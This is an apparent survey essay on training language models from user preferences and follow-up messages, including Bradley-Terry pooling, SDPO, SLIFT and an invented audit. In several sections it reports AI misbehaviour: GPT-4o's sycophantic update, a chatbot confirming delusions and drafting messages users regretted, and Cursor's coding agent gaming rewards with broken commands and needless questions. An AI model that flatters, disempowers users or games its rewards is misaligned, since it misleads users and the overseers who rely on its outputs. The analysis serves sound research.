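A different way of adding up the choices could produce a different winner. Averaging the groups' log-odds gives 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ 0.07, so A still wins narrowly. With this method, B would win if the minority grew beyond about 12 per cent, whereas with pooled choices the minority would have to pass 18 per cent. Averaging log-odds gives more weight to people who choose consistently, which is fair only if consistency reflects how much they care, and people can also be consistent about trivial matters.

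With three or more answers, the result also depends on which other answers were offered. Suppose answer C is a plan for the mother to stay in her own home with daily help, and 51 per cent of raters rank the answers A, C, B while the other 49 per cent rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: care home | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% |
| B: living together | 49% against A, 0% against C | 24.5% |
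| C: own home with help | 49% against A, 100% against B | 74.5% |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, given enough comparisons, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers in the order of these averages. The Borda count, an old voting rule, would produce the same ranking. So C comes first even though a narrow majority prefers A to C. If the developer had left B out, A would have beaten C by 51 to 49.

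Putting C first may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Pooling tends to favour answers that no group strongly opposes over answers that split people. But according to *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on moral choices in humanitarian aid, the same rule can put first an answer that harms a minority. This happens easily when there is no compromise to choose, as in the two-answer example.

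### Telling a firm minority from random choices

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement between groups from a slight preference that everyone shares, however many choices a developer collects. Such choices also can't reveal when raters found both answers unacceptable and picked one at random.

Two additions to the form would supply what is missing. One is to put the same question to some raters twice. In the example, two different raters would disagree 49.6 per cent of the time:

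2 × 0.545 × 0.455 ≈ 0.496

One rater answering twice would give different answers only 44.2 per cent of the time:

0.9 × (2 × 0.60 × 0.40) + 0.1 × (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.442

If all the raters were alike, both figures would be 49.6 per cent, so the difference of 5.4 points is evidence of lasting disagreement between people. Because the difference is small, a researcher would need roughly 640 pairs of each kind to reduce the margin of error to 5.4 points.

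The proof assumes that raters answer the second time without relying on their first answer. But people may remember what they chose and repeat it, which would look like firm conviction. Leaving a few weeks between the two questions should help. Saravanan and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic data.

The other addition is to let raters choose neither answer. A user who finds both versions of turn 2 insulting can then reject both, and the developer learns that the model needs a different one.

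Forced choices also hide the fact that some raters would accept several answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers one at a time as acceptable or not, and explained each judgement. Both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable answers to a question about the year of Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. For 79 per cent of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers were each acceptable to a majority of raters.

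That percentage is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it seems. Each answer had only three raters, and participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study shows how much acceptance a single-winner rule discards, but the written explanations are better evidence that people had coherent reasons for accepting different answers.

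### Reward models that represent disagreement

Several methods replace the single score with something that can represent both groups.

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a distribution of possible scores. In the two-answer example, the gap between A and B would have an average of about 0.07 and a standard deviation of about 1.0. A developer could tell from the large standard deviation that users disagree, even though the average gap is small. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, says the method detects when unrecorded circumstances affect people's choices and makes models less vulnerable to some attempts to get round their safety training.

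*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that an earlier model with an average and a spread performed only about as well as plain Bradley-Terry. It also notes that choices alone may not determine the spread, and proposes adding rough labels for whether each answer is good, normal or bad. Even a correctly estimated spread would show only that raters disagree about the care home, not which user belongs to which group.

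*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, or LoRe, in which the reward model learns a handful of basic scores and each individual rater gets a personal set of weights for combining them. In the example, one basic score might favour A by 0.41 and another favour B by 2.94. A majority rater would put all the weight on the first and a minority rater all the weight on the second. Someone who weighted them equally would score A 1.27 lower than B and choose A about 22 per cent of the time.

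Once the model has learned the basic scores, it can estimate a new person's weights from only a few choices. But the data must identify which choices came from the same person, so PRISM and Community Alignment would work, while HH-RLHF as released would not. AllotNet uses a related design in which recorded details about a person or case determine the weight given to each of several sets of values. The researchers tested it on an artificial population whose values they had set in advance. Such a test can show that the method recovers known groups, but not that real people fall into such groups.

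Another option is to train a separate model for each country. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did this in *PLURAL*, using about 500,000 comparisons based on the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into invented requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. The survey respondents never saw the requests or the replies.

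Agarwal and colleagues trained models for five of the countries. Training reduced the models' error, measured against a separate study of national cultures, by up to 27.7 per cent. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 evaluators also judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country than those of the comparison models. The evaluators saw only the prompts on which the two models differed most, and they judged what is typical of their country, not what they would want themselves. An Indian user who would rather find their mother a care home could be worse off with a model trained to give typically Indian answers.

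### When users approve of answers they may regret

Even a perfect record of who approved of what wouldn't show whether the approval lasted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

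A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales. The researchers looked separately for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The approval figures come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

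| What the chat could distort | A severe case | Rate of severe cases | Approval when there was moderate or severe potential | Approval when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | About 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude for moral judgement | About 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
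| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare overall, but moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In the conversations that raised concerns about value judgements, users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and accepted the verdict without objecting. These conversations are almost the opposite of a value clash, and users rate them favourably.

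Suppose the user in the example had asked whether their sister was selfish to suggest a care home, and Claude had said yes. The user might click thumbs-up, send the sister an angry message that Claude had drafted, and regret it the next day. Sharma and colleagues found similar cases, in which people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". A user who regretted the message but never returned to the chat would leave only the thumbs-up as feedback.

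The drop in approval after distorted actions and value judgements partly follows from how those groups were defined, because expressions of regret were among the signs the researchers used to identify them. Users who had adopted false beliefs, and mostly didn't regret it, continued to rate their chats highly. People who rate a chat with a thumb are also unusual, since they tend to do so when it has gone especially well or badly. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't show that the user liked the particular answer that raised concern.

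Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model gave higher scores to disempowering answers, which users had appeared to prefer. They wrote 3,600 conversations designed to invite such answers and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each. The researchers drew some of these answers, selected the one that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest, and repeated this with larger and larger draws. If the reward model had favoured disempowering answers, they would have become more common among the selected answers as the draws grew.

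Answers that could push people towards dependence stayed about as common as before. The reward model neither reproduced nor corrected the preference that the thumbs data suggest. The prompts were artificial and extreme, and the program that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference. The test gives no reason to think that reward models in general push people towards dependence, but it suggests that a developer who wants to prevent this must train against it separately.

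### Thumbs data in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually direct about how users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can affect training.

Developers often combine several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. OpenAI's update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

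An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights could do this. One answer gives the user a plan for living together, and another gives the same plan but also calls the sister selfish.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total at 90% main, 10% thumbs | Total at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Plan and condemnation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

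Training favours the plain plan when thumbs ratings have a small weight, but favours the answer condemning the sister when the two signals are weighted equally. Each signal's scores for the two answers are the same in both cases.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' positive response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side choices and usage, so a bias towards agreeable answers could affect both the training and the test of its results. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process at the time, and has since said it is adding one.

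We can't tell from this episode how much of the harm came from thumbs data, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and its explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once. Earlier the same week, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-down is still useful because, as OpenAI points out, it usually means something went wrong.

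### The case for comparisons

Defenders of preference data can fairly reply that many of these losses come from how developers collect comparisons, not from comparison itself. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express by choosing but hard to write down as rules. For example, many people could pick which of two answers shows more respect for a parent without being able to define respect.

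Comparisons are also cheap. PRISM's 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 in total. They scored 68,371 answers, so each answer cost about 23 pence. That includes pay for the time they spent on a detailed survey about themselves, but not the cost of the researchers or the models. Interviewing the same number of people about their objections would cost far more.

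A comparison can also include the earlier conversation. A developer could show annotators turns 1 to 3 of the example and ask them to choose between two versions of turn 4. They would then see the user's reason and could judge which plan took it seriously. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation, but accuracy stayed nearly constant after that, so a long context is not a major obstacle. Some newer reward models also take as input what the user wrote after the answer.

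Developers can also choose whom to ask. PRISM includes samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, sex and ethnicity, and Community Alignment has balanced subsets for all five of its countries. Developers who worry that a pool contains too few people who live with their parents can recruit more of them, but they can't choose which users click thumbs up or thumbs down.

These are good answers to the complaint that comparisons leave out context or use the wrong raters, but they don't settle how to combine the raters' choices. Raters recruited from one country may still be evenly divided. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49 per cent of young Malaysians supported privileges for the country's Bumiputera population, a category defined by ethnicity, and 48 per cent preferred equal treatment. A nationally representative sample would measure that split accurately, but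 a single reward score would narrowly favour the privileges.

Annotators who read turn 3 are also judging someone else's objection. They can say which plan seems more respectful, but they won't be living with the mother and don't know whether she would accept it.

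## Training on the user's next message

The log already contains the user's objection in the exchange about the mother, so a developer can train on it directly instead of asking annotators to judge it. The user's next message is a form of implicit feedback, which is evidence of approval or disapproval in what the user writes or does after an answer. Training methods differ mainly in how much of the message they use.

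Suppose the user writes, "In our family parents live with the children. Can you make a plan for that?"

| What the method uses | What it could learn from this message |
|---|---|
| The sign | The user disapproved of the care-home advice |
| The content | A plan for living together would have been a better answer |
| The whole text | Which words in the advice become less likely once the model has seen the objection |
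| Separate parts | Which parts should change the model's usual answer, and which apply only in some cases |
| An edit, if the user makes one | Which words to remove from the advice and what to put in their place |

### Approval or disapproval only

The early methods reduced the user's reply to a yes or a no. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that the chatbot BlenderBot had sent to members of the public to train a program to predict whether a message would get a certain reaction. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible messages at each turn, and the program picked the most promising one.

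| Reaction that the program looked for | Lead over the original chatbot | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new message, minus the share in which they preferred the original. Choosing messages that get replies made the chatbot more controversial but no more popular. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked people into replying. If replies are the measure, "That is wrong, you don't send your mother away for the sake of a job" would count in favour of the care-home advice.

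The percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 messages per version. With samples that small, the rise from 17 to 24.5 per cent could just about be chance, but the fall to 8.5 per cent is less likely to be. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that looking for joy also has a drawback, because a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at what users wrote, not just whether they replied. They ran their feedback detector over the whole LMSYS collection and extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 complaints for every expression of approval. They then trained three models on 8,448 answers that users had approved of. A human evaluator preferred the trained models to the originals in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons.

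The original versions had only learned to predict text, so training on almost any chats might have improved them. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original in 75 per cent of comparisons, against 78 per cent for the model trained on approved answers. With two other automatic judges, the gaps were 4 and 6 points. Selecting answers that users approved of therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from training on chats of any kind.

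Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried adding complaints with KTO, a training method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. This gained another 1 to 4 points. They used only complaints that openly told the model it was wrong, so they would have left out a user who just rephrased the question about the mother.

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had a model interpret the feedback on its own past actions. In their game, a person described abstract shapes and the model had to pick the right ones from a set of ten. The original version of the model then read the person's follow-up messages and labelled each action as approved or not. The researchers retrained the model on the approved actions and repeated the cycle.

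Over six rounds, the share of games the model completed rose from 31 to 82 per cent. Chen and colleagues also brought back the untrained model for the last round, and it completed only 33 per cent, so the rise didn't come only from players getting better at describing shapes.

Versions that also learned from disapproval did worse. Chen and colleagues explain that a penalty discourages one action without showing which of the many others would be right. This seriously limits the method for value clashes, where the user's message is usually a complaint. The game also differs from value clashes because the player knows which shapes are correct, while people can reasonably disagree about the best care for a mother.

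### Rewriting the answer to meet the complaint

A user's complaint often describes a better answer, and Liu and colleagues tested whether that description helps a model write one. They took 1,000 conversations from the LMSYS collection in which an answer had drawn negative feedback. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a new answer from the user's request alone and a revised answer from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model compared the answers twice, once with the complaint included in its input and once without it.

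| Comparison | First answer wins when the scorer sees the complaint | First answer wins when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against the old one | 81% | 86% |
| Revised answer against the old one | 89% | 61% |
| Revised answer against the fresh one | 48% | 19% |
| Old model's own second attempt against its first | 58% | 25% |

The 19 per cent is not as bad as it looks, because the revised answer fits a request in turn 3 that the scorer hasn't seen. Without that turn, a plan for the mother to move in is an odd reply to a general question about care, and a scorer could reasonably prefer an answer that covers several options. But a developer could accidentally lose an objection in the same way, by collecting better answers from users' complaints and then scoring them against the opening question alone.

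The 48 per cent is more surprising, because the revised answer had no advantage even when the scorer was shown what the user wanted. One possible reason is that the scorer was given the request and the complaint but not the old answer between them, which would have made a complaint such as "not like that" hard to interpret.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly simple two-part questions, and to 500 of the longer and more complex requests in WildBench.

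| Test | Source of the chats | Model | Fresh answers to random requests | Fresh answers to requests that led to complaints | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench | LMSYS | Mistral | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench | WildChat | Vicuna | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | WildChat | Mistral | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | LMSYS | Vicuna | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
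| WildBench | LMSYS | Mistral | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildBench | WildChat | Vicuna | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench | WildChat | Mistral | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on revised answers gave the best result in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and the worst in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its untrained score of 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on revised answers learns to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which makes its answers worse when the request is already clear. In the same way, a model might learn to suggest living together to people who asked for a list of care homes.

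These results suggest that value objections could get lost in training, but they don't prove it. Liu and colleagues didn't separate value objections from other complaints, and most feedback in such logs concerns missing detail or misread requests. Neither benchmark measures whether a model respects a family's way of life, so a model's WildBench score, for example, doesn't show how much it learned about values from complaints.

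### Using the whole message as hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on the user's message without labelling the message or writing a new answer. A model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's complaint. The method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), uses this ability by training the model to respond from the start as it would have if it had seen the user's reply.

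In this section, x is the conversation so far, y is the model's answer and o is the user's next message. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability.

1. The model writes y after seeing x. For each token, the developer records the probability that the model gave it.
2. The user replies with o.
3. The developer adds o to the prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. The same model then goes through its old answer again and gives each token a new probability.
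4. The developer compares the two probabilities of each token:

advantage = log(probability with o) − log(probability without o)

5. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the answer begins "Put your career first", and "career" had a probability of 0.6 when the model wrote it. Given the user's reply that parents in this family live with the children, the probability falls to 0.1. The advantage is ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79, so training makes the model less likely to write "career" at that point. A token whose probability stayed at 0.8 would have an advantage of zero, so training would not push its probability up or down.

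The same rule follows from treating the model with hindsight as a teacher. Let p(w) be the probability of the next token w without the objection, and q(w) its probability with the objection. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

KL = Σ p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w))

If "career" and "mother" were the only possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 before the objection and 0.1 and 0.9 after it, the divergence would be

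0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75

Training reduces this number while holding q fixed. A small change in p alters the divergence by

Σ (change in p(w)) × log(p(w)/q(w)) + Σ (change in p(w))

The second sum is always zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1. In the first sum, log(p(w)/q(w)) is the advantage with its sign reversed. The divergence therefore falls when probability moves from tokens with a negative advantage to tokens with a positive one, as in step 5. The divergence reaches zero when "career" has a probability of 0.1 before anyone objects.

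At that point, the model would treat every user who asks the opening question as if they had already made this objection. In practice, one message changes the model only slightly, and thousands of others change it in different ways. But the training objective does not limit what the model learns to families like this one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's hidden preferences. If the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as they assume, the advantage of a whole answer depends on how much more likely the user's message is after that answer than in general. Taken literally, this would give an answer that draws a complaint a positive advantage when it should get a negative one. "You don't send your mother away" is much more likely after care-home advice than after a plan for living together, so an ideal Bayesian would conclude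 that the answer had probably recommended a care home. SDPO avoids this problem only because it prompts the model to use the message as guidance. The experiments support the method better than the theory does.

### Results on real chats and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues took 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback, which gave about 50,000 user replies. They also drew an unselected sample of the same size. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

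| Test | Before training | Selected chats | Unselected chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they come from raw conversations without ratings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in those conversations, so the model was learning from reactions to other models' text. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas SDPO raised it to 46.1. This is good evidence that the users' replies contained something useful. As with Liu and colleagues' study, the tests can't show whether any of it concerned values.

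Messages unrelated to the answer also have little effect on training. After the model had drafted an email, the question "What is 27*4?" produced advantages close to zero, while a request for a formal tone produced strongly negative ones on words like "Hey" and "Quick". This keeps the model from learning nonsense when users change the subject, but it also means the model learns almost nothing when a user changes the subject after taking offence.

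To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues had one language model play a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's summaries suited this user better than the original model's in more than 85 per cent of comparisons, and after 200 exchanges in more than 95 per cent. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. In a longer test, another model learned three compatible preferences one after another, including a dislike of flattery, without forgetting the earlier ones.

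These simulated users had stable tastes, and after every answer they commented on those tastes and nothing else. The language model that played the user also judged the results. All the preferences concerned style, so the experiment shows that a model can quickly learn to be brief for a user who prefers it, but a preference for brevity is much easier to recognise than a view of family duty.

### Separating defaults from special cases

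Messages often mix several requests that shouldn't all affect the model in the same way. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts before training. Its method, SLIFT, has the model sort the parts by comparing them with the original request.

| Label | Test | Possible example | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every valid answer to the request must meet it | "That home closed in 2019" | Changes the default answer |
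| Spec | Some valid answers meet it and others don't | "In our family parents live with the children" | Teaches a refinement for suitable cases |
| Null | It is vague, unrelated or in conflict with the request | "Whatever" | None |

SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model. A "Generalist" learns the Fix parts through a version of SDPO and writes the first answer. A "Specialist" reads the request and that answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests a refinement, which the Generalist incorporates.

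On simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO raised it to 49.6. When Li and colleagues sent both Fix and Spec parts through the Generalist, a second model's score fell from 53.2 to 51.1, which supports their view that occasional preferences shouldn't become defaults. On real chats, SLIFT raised that second model's win rate by only about one point. Li and colleagues judged the feedback fully usable in half of the real tasks and 97 per cent of the simulated ones. This difference in feedback quality is also a reason to discount SDPO's personalisation results.

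SLIFT handles value objections better than a plain thumbs-down does, but it has weaknesses that its tests don't cover. What counts as a valid answer depends on the model's own judgment. If the model treats care homes as the normal choice, it will classify "you don't send your mother away" as an optional preference or as a conflict with the request. A model that favors the user's view might classify the same sentence as a Fix and apply it to everybody.

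The Specialist also receives the request without the person's history, so it has no basis for answering differently when two users from very different families ask the same opening question. It therefore can't learn which users a refinement suits, only which requests.

### Learning from edits

An edit shows what someone wanted changed. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Second Thoughts are Best* to train a model to repair text that violates common moral values. Their datasets paired a bad response with a good one in the same situation. An algorithm then found the smallest edit that would turn the bad response into the good one by inserting, deleting and replacing tokens.

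For example, "Find her a care home" becomes "Find her a room at home" by replacing "care" with "room" and inserting "at". If every operation counts as 1, the total is 2. If a replacement counts as 2, the total is 3, the same as for deleting "care" and inserting "room" and "at". The researchers varied these weights to get several sequences of edits for each pair of texts. They trained a version of GPT-2 to write out the edits before the final text, then used reinforcement learning to make the result fit the situation better.

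People rated how far each system had improved the original response, from 1 (not at all) to 7.

| System | Everyday moral choices | Chatbot answers | Excuses for not doing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.96 |
| InstructGPT | 4.20 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| Second Thoughts | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |

Second Thoughts had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on examples from the same datasets, while GPT-3 and InstructGPT had only a prompt. More distinctively, people could correct Second Thoughts by changing one step in its list of edits and letting it finish the rest. After these corrections, raters again scored it higher than the other two models, whose errors people had tried to fix by rewording the prompt.

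Ratings also varied with the raters' politics, falling by 0.12 to 0.16 points with each step towards Republican on a seven-point scale from Democrat to Republican. The difference across the whole scale, about 0.7 to 1 point, is larger than Second Thoughts' lead over InstructGPT on everyday moral choices. Raters evidently disagreed about what counted as an improvement, but the datasets had fixed the "good" version in advance.

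Later work has moved towards learning from users' own edits. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Gao and others that infers a user's preferences from changes to a model's text. Such edits would record that a user deleted the paragraph about a care home and added one about a downstairs bedroom, but not whether the user found the deleted paragraph offensive or merely irrelevant.

Li and colleagues avoid complete rewrites by a model because a model asked to correct one fact may also change the style and organisation, and training would copy those accidental changes too.

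### Training while people use the model

Some systems now learn continuously from their users. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents software that updates a personal assistant while it keeps working. The software takes two signals from each user reply: how good the last action was and what the assistant should have done differently. *HindSearch* (2026) explains that OpenClaw-RL turns the second signal into a written hint, shows the hint to a copy of the model and trains the assistant on the resulting change in probabilities. This is close to SDPO, except that the hint replaces the user's own words.

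The clearest disclosed use in a commercial product is at Cursor, which trains its coding agent, Composer, on live user behaviour. According to Daily Dose of DS, the company said in March 2026 that it based rewards on whether users kept an edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor could release an improved version every five hours. In a test against the previous version, users kept edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13 per cent less often.

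According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, the model also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, by issuing broken commands that escaped a penalty and by asking needless questions to put off edits. A general assistant trained to avoid complaints could likewise learn to answer questions about family with only "It depends on your values", which would reduce complaints but leave the user without a plan.

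Cursor's results concern code, where an edit the user keeps is reasonable evidence of quality. No company has comparably disclosed training a general chatbot directly on users' objections based on their values. Anthropic came close in its work on pushback about relationships, but it trained on artificial conversations modelled on real ones.

### How the training can go wrong

Polite replies from users can damage training more than angry ones. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models each simulated night on the attempts that a judge had accepted that day. One of the judges was a separate program that assessed the user's reactions. Its first version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The second version still counted it as success when users politely gave up, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after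 the first night.

A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models performed about as well as one that learned only from real successes, but their performance had declined by day 60 because the program accepted too few examples. Across 97 runs, models that learned from a higher share of failures tended to do worse (rank correlation −0.81).

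Kongsilp also tested customer-service tasks in which the customer couldn't see whether the agent had done the job. The program interpreted the customers' replies correctly, but 80 per cent of what it accepted was failed work that customers had thanked the agent for. A user who thanks a chatbot for condemning their sister is in a similar position, because they don't yet know how the quarrel will end. The thumbs-up ratings of disempowering chats had the same problem.

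Users can also approve of answers the model shouldn't have given. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS logs, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get round a model's safety training and praised it when it complied. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious users could deliberately teach a model harmful behaviour this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish honest from hostile feedback by itself, but they suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt.

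SDPO could also spread a model's tendency to give in to users, because the training signal depends on how well the model judges their objections. If the model tends to back down when a user writes "You're wrong, try again", it will assign a lower probability to its original answer after seeing that message. Training would then carry that shift into its first answers, before anyone has pushed back.

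| Failure | Example | Symptom to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for harmful compliance | "Perfect, you finally answered" after dangerous instructions | Toxic requests are over-represented among approved answers, and the trained model refuses less |
| Polite surrender read as success | "Thanks anyway, I'll ask my sister" | Approved answers come just before users leave or ask the same thing again |
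| Misread sarcasm | "Lovely. Shall I pack her bag now?" | Open complaints follow messages that the program marked as approval |
| Silent users missing | The user closes the window after the care-home advice | Complaints fall, but fewer users return after answers on the same subject |
| Rewarded capitulation | The model condemns the sister and the user thanks it | The trained model revises as readily after bare insistence as after a good reason |
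| Avoidance | "It depends on your values" | Complaints fall while questions and non-answers increase |

Of these problems, missing users are the hardest to correct. Pang and colleagues' "any reply" version counted a message as bad when the user left, but it didn't distinguish users who were offended from users who had simply finished. Methods that learn from the user's words can't learn from a response that gets no reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in their selected set because those had no next message. If people who value family duty tend to leave while others argue, the model will learn mostly from those who argue, however well the method interprets their messages.

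### An audit with held-out objections

A developer could test whether training keeps value objections by removing them from the training data and seeing what changes. None of the training studies above did this. A workable audit would have six steps.

1. Collect about 600 value objections from consenting users and have people code them with the six fields. Include objections that should not change the model's answer.
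2. Set aside 200 of them for testing. Split them by user, so that nobody contributes to both training and testing.
3. Train one copy of the model on ordinary chats plus the other 400 objections. Train a second copy with 400 more ordinary chats in their place, and keep everything else the same.
4. Train a third copy in which a simple "disapproved" label replaces the words of each objection. Comparing it with the first copy shows whether the words add anything.
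5. Test all the copies in new sessions with memory switched off. Give them the opening requests from the held-out episodes without the objections, along with requests from people who want the opposite.
6. Ask people from several traditions to judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Repeat the training a few times, since two runs on the same data can also differ.

Suppose the developer uses 200 requests for each test and gets these invented results.

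| Test | Trained without value objections | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer assumes a care home, though the family would object | 140 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| The first answer argues against a care home that the user has asked for | 6 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| The model changes its advice after bare insistence | 40 of 200 | 70 of 200 |

The unwanted assumption fell by 15 percentage points (first row; 95 per cent confidence interval about 6 to 24 points), but the model now resists people who have chosen a care home (second row) and gives in more easily (third row). It has learned to favour one family's way of life and to yield under pressure. A better result would be more first answers that include a question about where the mother and her family want her to live, with no rise in the other two rows.

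## Choosing which objections should change a model, and for whom

In the invented audit, the retrained model began arguing against care homes to people who had asked for one. A developer who has recorded an objection therefore has to decide whether it should change the model and, if so, for how many people.

### Five places to make a change

| Place | Possible change in the mother's case | Who gets different answers | How to undo it |
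|---|---|---|---|
| This chat | The model plans for living together | The user, until the chat ends | Say so, or start a new chat |
| The user's settings or memory | New chats start from the family's way of living | The user, in every later chat | Delete the saved note |
| A community's version | An assistant run by a carers' group assumes that parents live with their children | Everyone who uses that assistant | Use another assistant, or persuade the group |
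| The shared model | The model asks where the mother wants to live before it recommends anything | Everyone | Wait for the developer to retrain it |
| The platform's rules | The company forbids its chatbots to shame people over how they care for a parent | Everyone, including users who want a harsh character | Persuade the company |

Some communities already make simple versions of their own. Fan and colleagues describe how users of companion apps write a character's background and sample dialogue, then publish the character for others. A carers' group could write and share standing instructions for an assistant in the same way, without changing the model's weights.

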